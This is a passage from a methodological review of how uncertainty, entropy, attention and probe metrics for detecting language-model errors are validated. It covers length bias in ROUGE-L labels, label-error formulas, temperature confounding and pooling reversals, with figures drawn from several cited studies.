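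The overlap can also enter through training. Santilli and colleagues trained some probes on labels from a judging model and others on labels from a word-matching rule. If the rule that labelled a probe's training data also grades the probe, the probe has an advantage over metrics that weren't trained on those labels, because it can learn the rule's mistakes. They name the labelling rule beside each probe, so readers can spot the overlap.

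The most extreme case is a metric computed from the correct answer, such as the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest incorrect option. This difference is positive only when the model's top choice is correct, so its sign always separates right answers from wrong ones. Xiao (2026) notes in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias, in which the test under study contributes to the diagnosis used to check it.

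### Shared dependence on answer length

The metric and the criterion can come from separate sources and still both be affected by a third variable. The best-documented example is answer length.

Many studies of hallucination detection grade answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest run of words that appear in the same order in the model's answer and the reference, allowing gaps. Precision (P) is the matched share of the model's answer, recall (R) is the matched share of the reference, and the usual score combines them:

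$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A common rule counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference scores at least 0.3. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a twelve-word sentence containing the right year, while the reference was just "1813". Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so the answer scores 0.15 and counts as wrong. Another answer gave 23 as the number of episodes in a television season that had 24. One of its two words matches the reference, so it scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

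Many uncertainty metrics also penalise length. Sequence probability, for example, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9 and a twelve-token answer gets 0.28. The long answer about *Pride and Prejudice* is correct, but such a metric would rate it as risky and ROUGE-L would score it as wrong, so the metric would be credited with detecting an error.

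*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much this matters. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge that could see the reference answer, then computed each detector's AUROC under both sets of labels. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, with no worked examples in the prompt:

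| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Spread of the activations across dimensions | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Variation in activations between repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words, on average | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning between repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

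Under ROUGE-L, the best detector in the table is answer length, and semantic entropy comes last. Under the judge, semantic entropy comes first. Length still scores above chance, so Mistral's longer answers really were wrong somewhat more often, but perplexity now does worse than length. (The paper describes perplexity's fall as 45.9%, which is relative to the lower number. Relative to the higher one, it is 31%.)

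ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of these answers as correct and the judge counted 39.0%, which helps explain the size of the change. ROUGE-L therefore rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no facts. One repetition raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964.

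Some detectors scored about the same or better. Perplexity went from 0.709 to 0.700 for Llama on NQ-Open, even though it correlated strongly with answer length. Length-normalised entropy rose from 0.521 to 0.605, so ROUGE-L had made that detector look worse than it was. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed many of the gaps, probably because they led the models to write answers in the same format as the references.

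The judge can also be wrong. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with the judge much more than with ROUGE-L (0.72 against 0.14 on the paper's agreement measure). But the researchers had picked those answers to examine conflicts between the judge's labels and ROUGE-L's, so the figures don't measure how often either is right on ordinary answers.

Santilli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a broader design that covered eight uncertainty methods, seven labelling rules, four datasets and four models. Changing only the labelling rule changed which methods ranked highest. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive under rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when models judged the answers. On the 450 answers that people had graded, judging models agreed best with the human grades. The two studies share three datasets and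 a version of Mistral 7B, so they aren't entirely independent, but they used different judges.

A version of ROUGE-L that uses recall alone doesn't penalise extra words. It would accept the answer about *Pride and Prejudice*, but also one that listed every year from 1800 to 1820. Removing the dependence on length this way rewards the model for hedging.

### Random label error and shared label error

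A short formula gives the effect of random grading errors on AUROC. Let r be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and w the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If grading errors are unrelated to the metric among right answers, and also among wrong answers, a derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (r + w - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

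The factor r + w − 1 is at most 1, so random errors pull the AUROC towards chance. The factor is the same for every metric, so as long as it is positive, the errors don't change which metric is best, apart from sampling noise. A metric with a true AUROC of 0.5 will still score 0.5 on average.

Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader flips each label with probability p. Then r and w are both 1 − p, and the formula becomes the one that Ielanskyi and colleagues give:

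$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}(1-2p) + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. The loss is greater when errors are rare. If only one answer in ten is wrong, flipping 10% of labels means that half the answers labeled wrong are actually correct, so w falls to 0.5 and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65. A metric that shows a weak association with a noisy criterion may therefore be better than it appears.

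Errors shared by a metric and its criterion can make the metric appear to predict correctness when it does not. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are right. A metric that only separates long from short has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the grading rule marks 40 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Long answers are then 90 of the 140 labelled wrong but only 10 of the 60 labelled right, so the metric's AUROC rises to 0.74 (counting ties as half).

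If the same 40 mistakes had been split equally between short and long answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5. The labels agree with the truth on 80% of answers in both cases, but the AUROC depends on which answers the grader gets wrong, so reporting its overall agreement with humans isn't enough.

Averaging over several judges doesn't fix shared error if they all make the same mistakes. It only makes the wrong number more precise.

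### Whether any criterion is independent enough

One might object that no criterion for validating an internal-state metric could be independent, if independence means having nothing in common with the metric. The metric and the grade both depend on the model's answer. Obscure questions raise a model's entropy, and their answer keys probably also contain more mistakes.

Xiao expresses this concern mathematically. Suppose a detector's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy criterion labels a case positive whenever its score is above 0.5. The AUROC against the proxy is then 1. If the real outcome matches the proxy on a random fraction a of cases and contradicts it on the rest, the AUROC against the real outcome is a. So if the proxy is right 60% of the time, the AUROC against the real outcome is only 0.6, and if it is right half the time, the detector is no better than chance.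 A high AUROC against a proxy therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the detector predicts the outcome the proxy stands for.

Xiao's result is about what follows from the proxy score alone, and a team can collect more than that. The formula for random error requires only that the criterion's *errors* don't depend on the metric once the truth is known, which a team can check on a sample. This is much weaker than requiring that the criterion and the metric have nothing in common. The criterion may still depend on the answer, as any grade must.

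The team in the constructed example could draw 100 of its 500 answers at random and have people grade them carefully without seeing the entropy or the original labels. Among the answers people graded correct, the team would compare the entropy of those the original criterion accepted with the entropy of those it rejected. If the rejected answers have clearly higher entropy, the criterion's errors are making the metric look better than it is. The team would repeat the comparison among the answers people graded wrong, where lower entropy in the accepted answers would indicate the same problem. The sample has to be random because answers picked for their disagreements, like the 200 in *The Illusion of Progress*, can't be used to estimate how common the errors are.

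Simple baselines help too. If answer length or the wording of the prompt predicts the labels as well as the metric does, the team has no evidence that looking inside the model adds anything. A second criterion with different weaknesses also helps, provided the team chooses both criteria before seeing the results. Choosing afterwards can inflate a metric's ranking. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that one simple metric, based on the least probable token in an answer, ranked in the top three on 12.5% of their question-answering datasets when they averaged over judges, and on 50% when they picked the labelling rule that suited it best.

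The objection is strongest when the reported effect is small. In the example with short and long answers, a rule that wrongly rejected only 5 of the 50 correct long answers would give the worthless metric an AUROC of about 0.53. An error of that size could explain a reported AUROC of 0.53 but not one of 0.75.

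## Separating the effect of the manipulation from the metric's link to errors

Even with a sound criterion, the team can make a mistake in the analysis. Suppose it runs its questions at three temperatures, grades every answer against a good key, and finds that entropy and the error rate rise together. This can happen even if, at any one temperature, entropy doesn't help predict which answers are wrong.

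### Temperature as a common cause

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. Temperature has an arrow to entropy because of the softmax formula. When the model samples its answers, temperature can also have an arrow to errors, since a higher setting makes the model pick improbable tokens more often. These two arrows are enough to make entropy and errors correlate across temperatures. The team is looking for a connection between entropy and errors at a fixed temperature. For example, if a model knows little about a subject, its answers on that subject may have both higher entropy and more errors, which would let the team use entropy to spot risky answers.

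Temperature is a common cause of the metric's value and the errors, or a confounder. In a made-up example of how much correlation this can produce, the team collects 100 answers at each of three temperatures. At each temperature, the metric has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is unrelated to correctness.

| Temperature | Mean metric | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC at this temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
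| Low | 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 60 | 40 | 0.5 |
| High | 3 | 40 | 60 | 0.5 |

The three averages fall on a straight line, so the mean metric and accuracy have a correlation of −1. Over the 300 individual answers, the covariance between the metric and correctness is −0.133, and all of it comes from differences between temperatures. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.87 and 0.49, gives a correlation of about −0.31. With 300 answers, the p-value would be below one in a million.

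The pooled AUROC is also misleading. The 120 wrong and 180 right answers form 21,600 pairs. In 11,600 of them the wrong answer came from the higher temperature, in 3,600 it came from the lower one, and in 6,400 both answers came from the same temperature. The metric ranks nearly all of the first group correctly, nearly all of the second incorrectly, and half of the third correctly by chance, so the AUROC is about 0.68. Using each run's temperature as the score, with no information from the model, would give the same AUROC to within 0.01.

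Pooling can also make a good metric look bad. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy barely changed with temperature on any of five benchmarks. Suppose accuracy in the made-up example were 60% at every temperature, and the metric had an AUROC of 0.80 within each. The pooled AUROC would be only about 0.61, because in most pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the metric would differ more with temperature than with correctness.

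### Analysing each setting, then combining

The remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only when they come from the same temperature. The team computes an AUROC for each setting and averages the results, which gives 0.5 in the first example and 0.80 in the second. It could also weight each setting by its number of right–wrong pairs (1,600, 2,400 and 2,400 in the first example), so that a setting with very few errors doesn't count as much as the others. A regression can do the same job:

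$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})} = a_T + b\,m$$

Here m is the metric and each temperature has its own constant, $a_T$, which absorbs that temperature's overall error rate. The coefficient b then reflects only the relationship between the metric and errors within temperatures. In the first example, b would be zero apart from sampling noise, whereas using a single constant for all three temperatures would make it clearly positive.

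Results for each model and temperature are worth publishing alongside the average. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports the AUROC of eight uncertainty methods on TriviaQA at four temperatures. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.58 to 0.73, while that of another method, VU, fell from 0.70 to 0.58, so which of the two is better depends on the temperature. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) pools five models and four temperatures and reports an AUROC of 0.762 for its preferred metric and 0.600 for a simpler one. Differences between models or temperatures could have contributed to that gap. Its separate analysis of each of the 20 combinations is safer evidence, and the preferred metric did better in 17 of them.

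Asking the same 500 questions at three temperatures doesn't give the team 1,500 independent observations, because an oddly worded question is odd at every temperature. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which reused 30 items at five temperatures, discusses this problem and warns that its comparison might come out differently with other items. It recommends a hierarchical model, which estimates one trend across all the temperatures while allowing each to deviate from it. A simpler precaution is to resample whole questions, with all their answers, when computing confidence intervals.

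### Which differences to hold fixed

Pooling answers across questions can create the same problem as pooling them across temperatures. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten answers have a certainty score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers have a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because all answers to the same question have the same score.

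They found much the same in real data from five models answering competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Negative entropy, which is higher when the model is more certain, had a pooled AUROC of 0.707. Its AUROC was 0.709 for right and wrong answers to different questions and 0.509 for answers to the same question. The gap between the first- and twentieth-ranked logits did somewhat better, at 0.799 pooled, 0.801 across questions and 0.583 within them. The pooled numbers are close to the cross-question ones because nearly all pairs in a large dataset come from different questions.

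Whether a difference between questions is a nuisance depends on what the metric is for. A score that picks out hard questions can help a hospital decide which ones to pass to a doctor, but it can't help a program choose the best of ten answers to one question. Temperature is a simpler case. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, so a warning that only reflects that setting adds no information.

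Holding a question fixed can leave very few errors or successes to compare. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found that correct solutions had lower entropy than incorrect ones across a whole dataset at higher temperatures, and within an easy problem at T = 1. On one hard problem, the correct solutions didn't reliably have lower entropy, but only 2 of the 1,024 solutions were correct, too few to estimate a relationship.

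Published rankings can depend on whether researchers pool the data. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence scores on four sets of questions, with accuracies from about 40% to over 80%. A score called Semantic Volume beat one of the paper's own scores by 0.637 to 0.612 on the pooled questions, but trailed it by 0.602 to 0.610 when averaged over the four sets. The margins are small, but one would expect this reversal if some of Semantic Volume's lead came from distinguishing easy sets from hard ones.

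*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) looked for signs of difficulty in text from several African languages and found that pooling the languages could overstate or understate how strongly a candidate sign correlated with the outcome. Controlling for language reduced one candidate's correlation from 0.296 to 0.061 and changed another's from −0.009 to −0.127. Selecting by the pooled correlations would have kept the first candidate and discarded the second.

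Averaging within groups isn't always right either, because a single alarm threshold may have to cover several tasks, and then comparisons between tasks matter. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each of three groups but ranks answers from different groups only by their group. Its AUROC is only 0.67 in an equal mixture of the groups. A second score has an AUROC of 0.71 both in every group and in the mixture, so its AUROC is higher than the first score's in the mixture but lower in every group.

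They also found such reversals in published results for 35 uncertainty methods on 11,019 answers from one language model. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another on all four tasks but lost to it on some mixture of them. All 66 reversals disappeared when they converted each method's scores to ranks within each task, using a conversion fitted on separate data. A team whose system runs at several temperatures could similarly convert entropy to ranks within each temperature. It should still report the results within each temperature, because changes in temperature can't produce those by themselves.

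### Why a temperature sweep doesn't test whether entropy causes errors

The team chose the temperatures itself, so if errors rise with temperature, it can be confident that temperature is the cause. One might object that comparing answers only within settings ignores this evidence. The team might also hope to use it to show that high entropy causes errors.

Economists often reason this way, using a technique called instrumental variables. They find something that shifts a suspected cause, measure how much the outcome shifts with it, and divide:

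$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\text{change in outcome}}{\text{change in suspected cause}}$$

In the made-up data, moving from the low to the medium temperature raises the metric by 1 and the error rate by 20 percentage points. Dividing the second change by the first gives an estimated effect of 20 points per unit of the metric, even though the metric was unrelated to correctness at every temperature. This estimate is valid only if the manipulation affects the outcome solely through the suspected cause, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Temperature violates this condition because it changes the whole probability distribution from which the model samples, and entropy is only a summary of that distribution.

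Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. Doubling the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33 and raises the entropy to 0.64. If the more likely option is correct, the chance of sampling a wrong answer rises from 20% to 33%. If the more likely option is wrong, it falls from 80% to 67%. If the model always picks the more likely option, its answer stays the same. The same increase in entropy can therefore come with more errors, fewer errors or the same number, depending on which option is correct and how the model chooses.

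Philosophers of causation face a general version of this difficulty. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers when an action counts as an intervention on a particular variable. One proposal is that it counts if it produces the outcomes that the causal model predicts for that intervention. But to apply this to temperature and entropy, the team would already have to know how errors respond when entropy alone changes, which is what it wanted to find out. The paper cites an argument by Baumgartner and Drouet that interventionist reasoning alone can't justify treating something as an intervention on a given variable. Some outside knowledge of the system is necessary. The team has this knowledge for a language model, because the sampling code shows that temperature acts directly on the choice of tokens.

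Engineers can sometimes rule out the other paths by design. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network in which every path from the input to the prediction passes through a layer of concepts, so a change to the input can affect the prediction only by changing that layer. Output entropy is usually not on the path to the prediction, because the researcher computes it from the model's probabilities and the model never uses it. The puzzle solver that uses entropy to decide which position to fill next is an exception, since changing the computed entropy can change the solution.

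### Raising entropy in a speech-recognition system

Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, tested a causal claim about entropy using a separately measured outcome. They trained many versions of models that correct a speech recogniser's transcripts, using data with different kinds of added noise. Versions with higher average output entropy tended to make fewer mistakes when their scores were combined with the recogniser's, but more mistakes when they chose words without the recogniser's scores. Both patterns had clear exceptions.

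Koch and colleagues suspected that a less confident corrector might work better when combined with the recogniser. To test this, they varied the softmax temperature of a corrector trained without added noise, whose average entropy was 1.34, from 0.5 to 3.5. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of a reference transcript. The table gives some of the results on the harder of two test sets. DSR and DLM-sum are two ways of combining the models, and DLM-sum uses several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts instead of one.

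| Temperature | Word error rate, DSR (%) | Word error rate, DLM-sum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.17 | 3.97 |
| 1.0 | 4.02 | 3.89 |
| 1.2 | 3.99 | 3.87 |
| 2.0 | 4.03 | 4.09 |
| 3.5 | 4.14 | 4.24 |

The largest improvement over T = 1 was 0.03 points. Retraining with a different random seed moved results by up to 0.06 points from the average, so this gain is indistinguishable from no improvement. By contrast, their best recipe for adding noise to the training data reached 3.70% with DSR and 3.53% with DLM-sum. They conclude that entropy is "not causally related" to performance and is a consequence of some other factor.

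The design is much better than the temperature test because it measures errors against reference transcripts, and the error rate could have fallen. The result is good evidence that flattening this model's output doesn't reproduce the benefit of training on noisier data, and it counts against the idea that any way of raising average entropy would help.

The broader conclusion that entropy has no causal role doesn't follow. Softmax temperature rescales the scores by the same factor at every word. Training might instead raise entropy only where the recogniser is likely to be wrong, which could reduce errors even if uniform flattening doesn't. A violation of the exclusion restriction can also hide an effect as well as create one. Temperature could reduce errors through one path and increase them through another, leaving little overall change.

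The way the system combines scores raises another doubt. It multiplies the corrector's log probabilities by a weight, λ, and adds them to the recogniser's. With temperature, the corrector's contribution for a word with logit z is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{z}{T} - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j/T}\right)$$

Doubling both T and λ leaves the first term unchanged. Koch and colleagues retuned the weights when they evaluated different training checkpoints. If they also retuned them for each temperature, this would have undone part of the manipulation.

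The experiment also does not show whether entropy is useful for predicting errors. A metric can predict errors without causing them, and most proposals for internal-state metrics only need the metric to predict. The experiment does not test individual transcripts either, since the original pattern was a comparison between trained models.

### What a manipulation can show

As a manipulation check, the temperature test catches more bugs if the team looks at the size of the change as well as its direction. For the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0, the code should return 0.52 and 0.91 nats. If it returns 0.76 and 1.31, it is using base-2 logarithms.

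A manipulation can also change one quantity without a corresponding change in another, which psychologists call a dissociation. For example, if a model always picks the likeliest token, raising the temperature increases entropy but doesn't change accuracy. The level of entropy therefore can't by itself determine the chance of error, and an alarm threshold chosen at one temperature may not work at another. Koch and colleagues also found a dissociation, between average entropy and word error rate. Dissociations can refute the claim that a metric's level has a fixed meaning, but not the claim that the metric ranks answers usefully at one setting.

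A temperature experiment that records correctness as a separate outcome can measure the effect of temperature on errors, which someone choosing a temperature for a product needs to know. To measure the effect of anything else on errors, such as the model's confidence, the team needs a manipulation that changes that factor without also affecting errors some other way.

### The causal theory of validity

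*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer meets this standard because heating a room raises its reading, but a calendar doesn't, however closely the date tracks the temperature through spring. This is a serious argument that validation needs interventions and that correlations with a criterion aren't enough. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the same standard to psychological research on language models. If validity is causal, the natural test is to change the attribute and watch the metric, and a team that raises a model's sampling temperature may think it is doing this.

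But the theory requires the change to reach the metric through the attribute. Squeezing a thermometer's bulb pushes the liquid up without warming the room. Raising the softmax temperature similarly increases entropy directly through the formula. Even if the model samples its answers and makes more mistakes at the higher temperature, those mistakes don't cause the rise in entropy. Borsboom and colleagues say that validation should study "the processes that convey the effect of the measured attribute on the test scores". By that standard, the temperature test fails because it bypasses those processes.

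It is also hard to count entropy as a measure of reliability under Borsboom's theory. A model's confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia comes from its training, and the fact that the answer is wrong doesn't affect its logits. More plausibly, something like the amount of good training data on a subject affects both entropy and accuracy. Entropy would then be useful for predicting errors without measuring reliability. A proponent could say that entropy measures the model's internal uncertainty instead, but would then have to show that such uncertainty exists.

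*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) considers that first condition demanding for claims about language models. It favors judging a measure by whether it relates to other measures as theory predicts. The dispute matters more to a team that says its metric reveals what a model knows than to one that only wants to catch wrong answers, since the second team only needs the metric to predict correctness.

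Either team could run a better intervention with the softmax temperature fixed. It could give the model short passages containing the answers to its questions, then replace the crucial sentence in half of them with an irrelevant one of the same length. The team would first confirm that accuracy fell, then check whether entropy rose, which no formula guarantees. It would also need to compare the entropy of right and wrong answers separately for the intact and altered passages. If entropy rose but didn't distinguish right from wrong answers within either set, it would indicate only that the sentence was missing. Pooling the two sets would then repeat the original mistake, with the missing sentence instead of the temperature as the common cause of high entropy and errors.

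## What attention and entropy metrics show when tested against correct answers

Several research groups have tested attention and entropy metrics against correct answers, which the team in the constructed example did not do. The results vary widely between metrics, models and datasets. One of the highest scores comes from data in which answer length alone nearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

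### Output entropy

Output entropy, the team's own metric, ranges from no better than chance to moderately useful. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* tested length-normalised entropy on eight question sets. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.50 on real search queries, 0.54 on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems, and 0.72 on a set of simpler arithmetic problems. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.50 on GSM8K and 0.75 on trivia questions, so testing only on trivia would overstate how well the metric works on GSM8K.

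*The Illusion of Progress* tested length-normalised entropy against a judging model's labels on two models and three datasets, where it scored between 0.60 and 0.66. Semantic entropy scored higher, from 0.70 to 0.83, but it needs several answers to each question (ten in this study).

Reliable labels can test a metric only if someone compares the two. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) had two people judge four small models' answers to 790 questions, and the judges agreed 88% of the time. But the entropy results are averages for each model, from 0.12 for the most confident to 0.68 for the least, so they can't show whether a model's high-entropy answers are more likely to be wrong.

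### Attention to images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, which they divide into patches. People often display the attention weights on the patches as a heatmap and trust the answer more if the heatmap is sharply focused. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) call this the Attention–Confidence Assumption and test it on three families of open-weight models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

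Their main analysis pooled 3,090 items. POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, supplied 1,000. Another 2,000 were questions about counting and spatial relations with manually checked answers, and 90 were open-ended. The labels came from reference answers, so they didn't depend on attention. For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads and answer tokens, then computed the entropy of the averaged map. They also counted the separate regions that held the top 30% of the attention.

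Entropy had a correlation of −0.012 with correctness (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024), and the number of regions had one of 0.001. If the entropies roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.012 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.51, and −0.047 to only about 0.53.

A pooled correlation near zero could result from opposite relationships in different kinds of question cancelling out, and Mann and colleagues suggest that it does. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures they examined, attention was tightly focused on the right object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. They say these cases come from POPE, but POPE asks only about objects, so it's unclear where the rainy-day question came from. Opposite relationships also can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.505 for every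 model on POPE alone, where all the questions have the same form.

The result applies to attention averaged across heads, which makes two heads that focus sharply on different patches look like divided attention. When the researchers used only the heads with the most direct influence on the output, the best R² was still below 0.01 for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but it was 0.08 for PaliGemma. An R² of 0.08 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, which is weak but larger than the paper's description, "near-random", suggests.

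A different way of combining attention heads gave a positive result on image captions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, had MiniGPT-4 describe 500 photographs and used existing annotations to identify objects it had made up. They took the largest weight that any head gave each image patch, and found higher entropy when the model was naming a made-up object than a real one (p < 0.001). With enough words, even a tiny difference can produce such a p-value, so this doesn't show that entropy would be a good detector of made-up objects. It does suggest that Mann and colleagues' result may not hold for single words or for other ways of combining heads.

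### Why attention can be necessary while its sharpness is uninformative

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They report no comparison with hiding random patches, so part of the loss may come from hiding that much of the picture. Still, some loss would be expected when the models can't see the patches they attend to most.

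The masking result doesn't conflict with the near-zero correlation. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and attention brings in the needed information for all of them, but later layers process it incorrectly for 300. Hiding the important patches would lower accuracy because the later layers would no longer receive that information. With the patches visible, though, attention brings in the information equally well for the 700 right answers and the 300 wrong ones, so it can't be used to predict which answers are right. The masking experiment measures the effect of removing the information, which the correlation can't measure because it only compares answers the model gave while it had the information.

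Mann and colleagues report a case in which LLaVA was shown a picture of three baseball players. Its attention formed three separate regions, but it answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. If the three regions were the three players, the model made its mistake after locating them.

Entropy also doesn't depend on where attention goes. A head that puts 90% of its weight on a dog has the same entropy as one that puts 90% on the sofa behind it, if both spread the rest in the same way. Location seems to matter, however. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles, found a correlation of 0.34 between correctness and the attention a model gave to the correct option. But even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, models were right only 35.7% of the time, compared with over 80% for people. Users can't detect errors with this score, because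 they would need to know the correct option to compute it.

### What trained classifiers find

Entropy reduces an attention map to a single number. To see what this loses, Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on LLaVA's averaged maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per answer. The network reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, while the entropy of the same maps scored 0.504. Attention therefore carries information about errors that entropy does not capture. A classifier given only 11 summary features, such as entropy and the number of regions, was right 52–55% of the time across the three families.

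Probes on hidden states, the activations passed from one layer to the next, did much better on POPE. The researchers chose the best layer for each model on one set of questions and scored the probe on another. The AUROC was 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. On other benchmarks, the probes had a smaller advantage over output confidence (the probability a model gave its own answer), and sometimes output confidence did better. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same three models, gives the figures for general questions about pictures (VQAv2) and questions about text in pictures (TextVQA).

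| Model | POPE, confidence | POPE, probe | VQAv2, confidence | VQAv2, probe | TextVQA, confidence | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.541 | 0.956 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.554 | 0.738 | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.532 | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

On POPE, confidence and output entropy (0.50 to 0.52) were close to chance for all three models. On VQAv2, however, confidence beat the probe for two of the three, so POPE alone would have given a misleading impression of both methods.

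The highest scores also need replicating. A fifth of POPE is 200 questions, and Qwen2-VL gets 87.4% of POPE right, so its score of 0.971 depends on about 25 wrong answers. For LLaVA, the paper recommends probing layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero. But it also reports an AUROC of only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last hidden state, and it doesn't explain the difference.

Even a replicated AUROC would show only that a probe predicts errors. Researchers steer the model to test whether it uses the information the probe reads.

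### The truth margin

Mann and colleagues also report a score called the truth margin. They compute it with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, giving the logits the model would have produced if it had stopped there. For layer $\ell$, with logits $z_\ell$ and reference answer $y^*$, the truth margin is

$$\Delta M_\ell = z_\ell(y^*) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_\ell(y)$$

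At the final layer, these are the model's actual logits, so a positive margin means that the model's top token is the reference answer. The AUROC is therefore determined by construction, as it is for any score whose sign comes from the answer key. If the model always picks its top token and the answer is one token long, the AUROC is 1, even with random weights, as long as the model gets at least one answer right and one wrong.

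Suppose a model is asked whether a picture contains a chair, and its final logits are 4 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", with every other token far below. The margin of the correct answer over the incorrect one is 3 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −3 if it is "No". The model's activations are identical in both cases, so the difference in margin comes only from the answer key.

Someone using the model has no answer key, so they can compute only the gap between the top two logits, which is 3 whether the answer is right or wrong. When "Yes" and "No" have nearly all the probability, this gap ranks answers in the same order as output confidence, which scored only 0.53 to 0.55 on POPE. Almost all of the final margin's apparent power to detect errors would therefore come from its sign, which can't be determined without the key.

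Mann and colleagues report AUROCs for the margin of 0.722 for LLaVA, 0.701 for PaliGemma and 0.634 for Qwen2-VL. They don't state the layer, but scores so far below 1 on yes-or-no questions suggest an earlier one. The result isn't guaranteed at an earlier layer, because later layers can still change the answer. The margin still can't be used to warn of a wrong answer, because calculating it requires the reference answer at every layer.

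A researcher who has the correct answers can use the margin to help locate where a model settles on an answer. In LLaVA, the margin stayed near zero through layer 16, began to separate right from wrong answers around layer 21, and separated them most at layer 24. PaliGemma's separation peaked at layer 14 of 18. The researchers also estimated how much of the margin's growth came from each layer's feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, rather than its attention parts. The feed-forward share was 82% for LLaVA, 68% for Qwen2-VL and 48% for PaliGemma. Right answers end with a positive margin by definition, but when the margin grows and which parts of the network increase it are facts about the model. A team could use them to choose where to try a probe that doesn't need the answer key.

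### First-layer attention when evidence is supplied

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the highest AUROC for plain attention entropy. The study used 400 items from HaluEval-QA, each with an evidence passage, a question and an answer. First-layer entropy, measured at the last token of the answer and averaged over heads, reached an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.902 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B.

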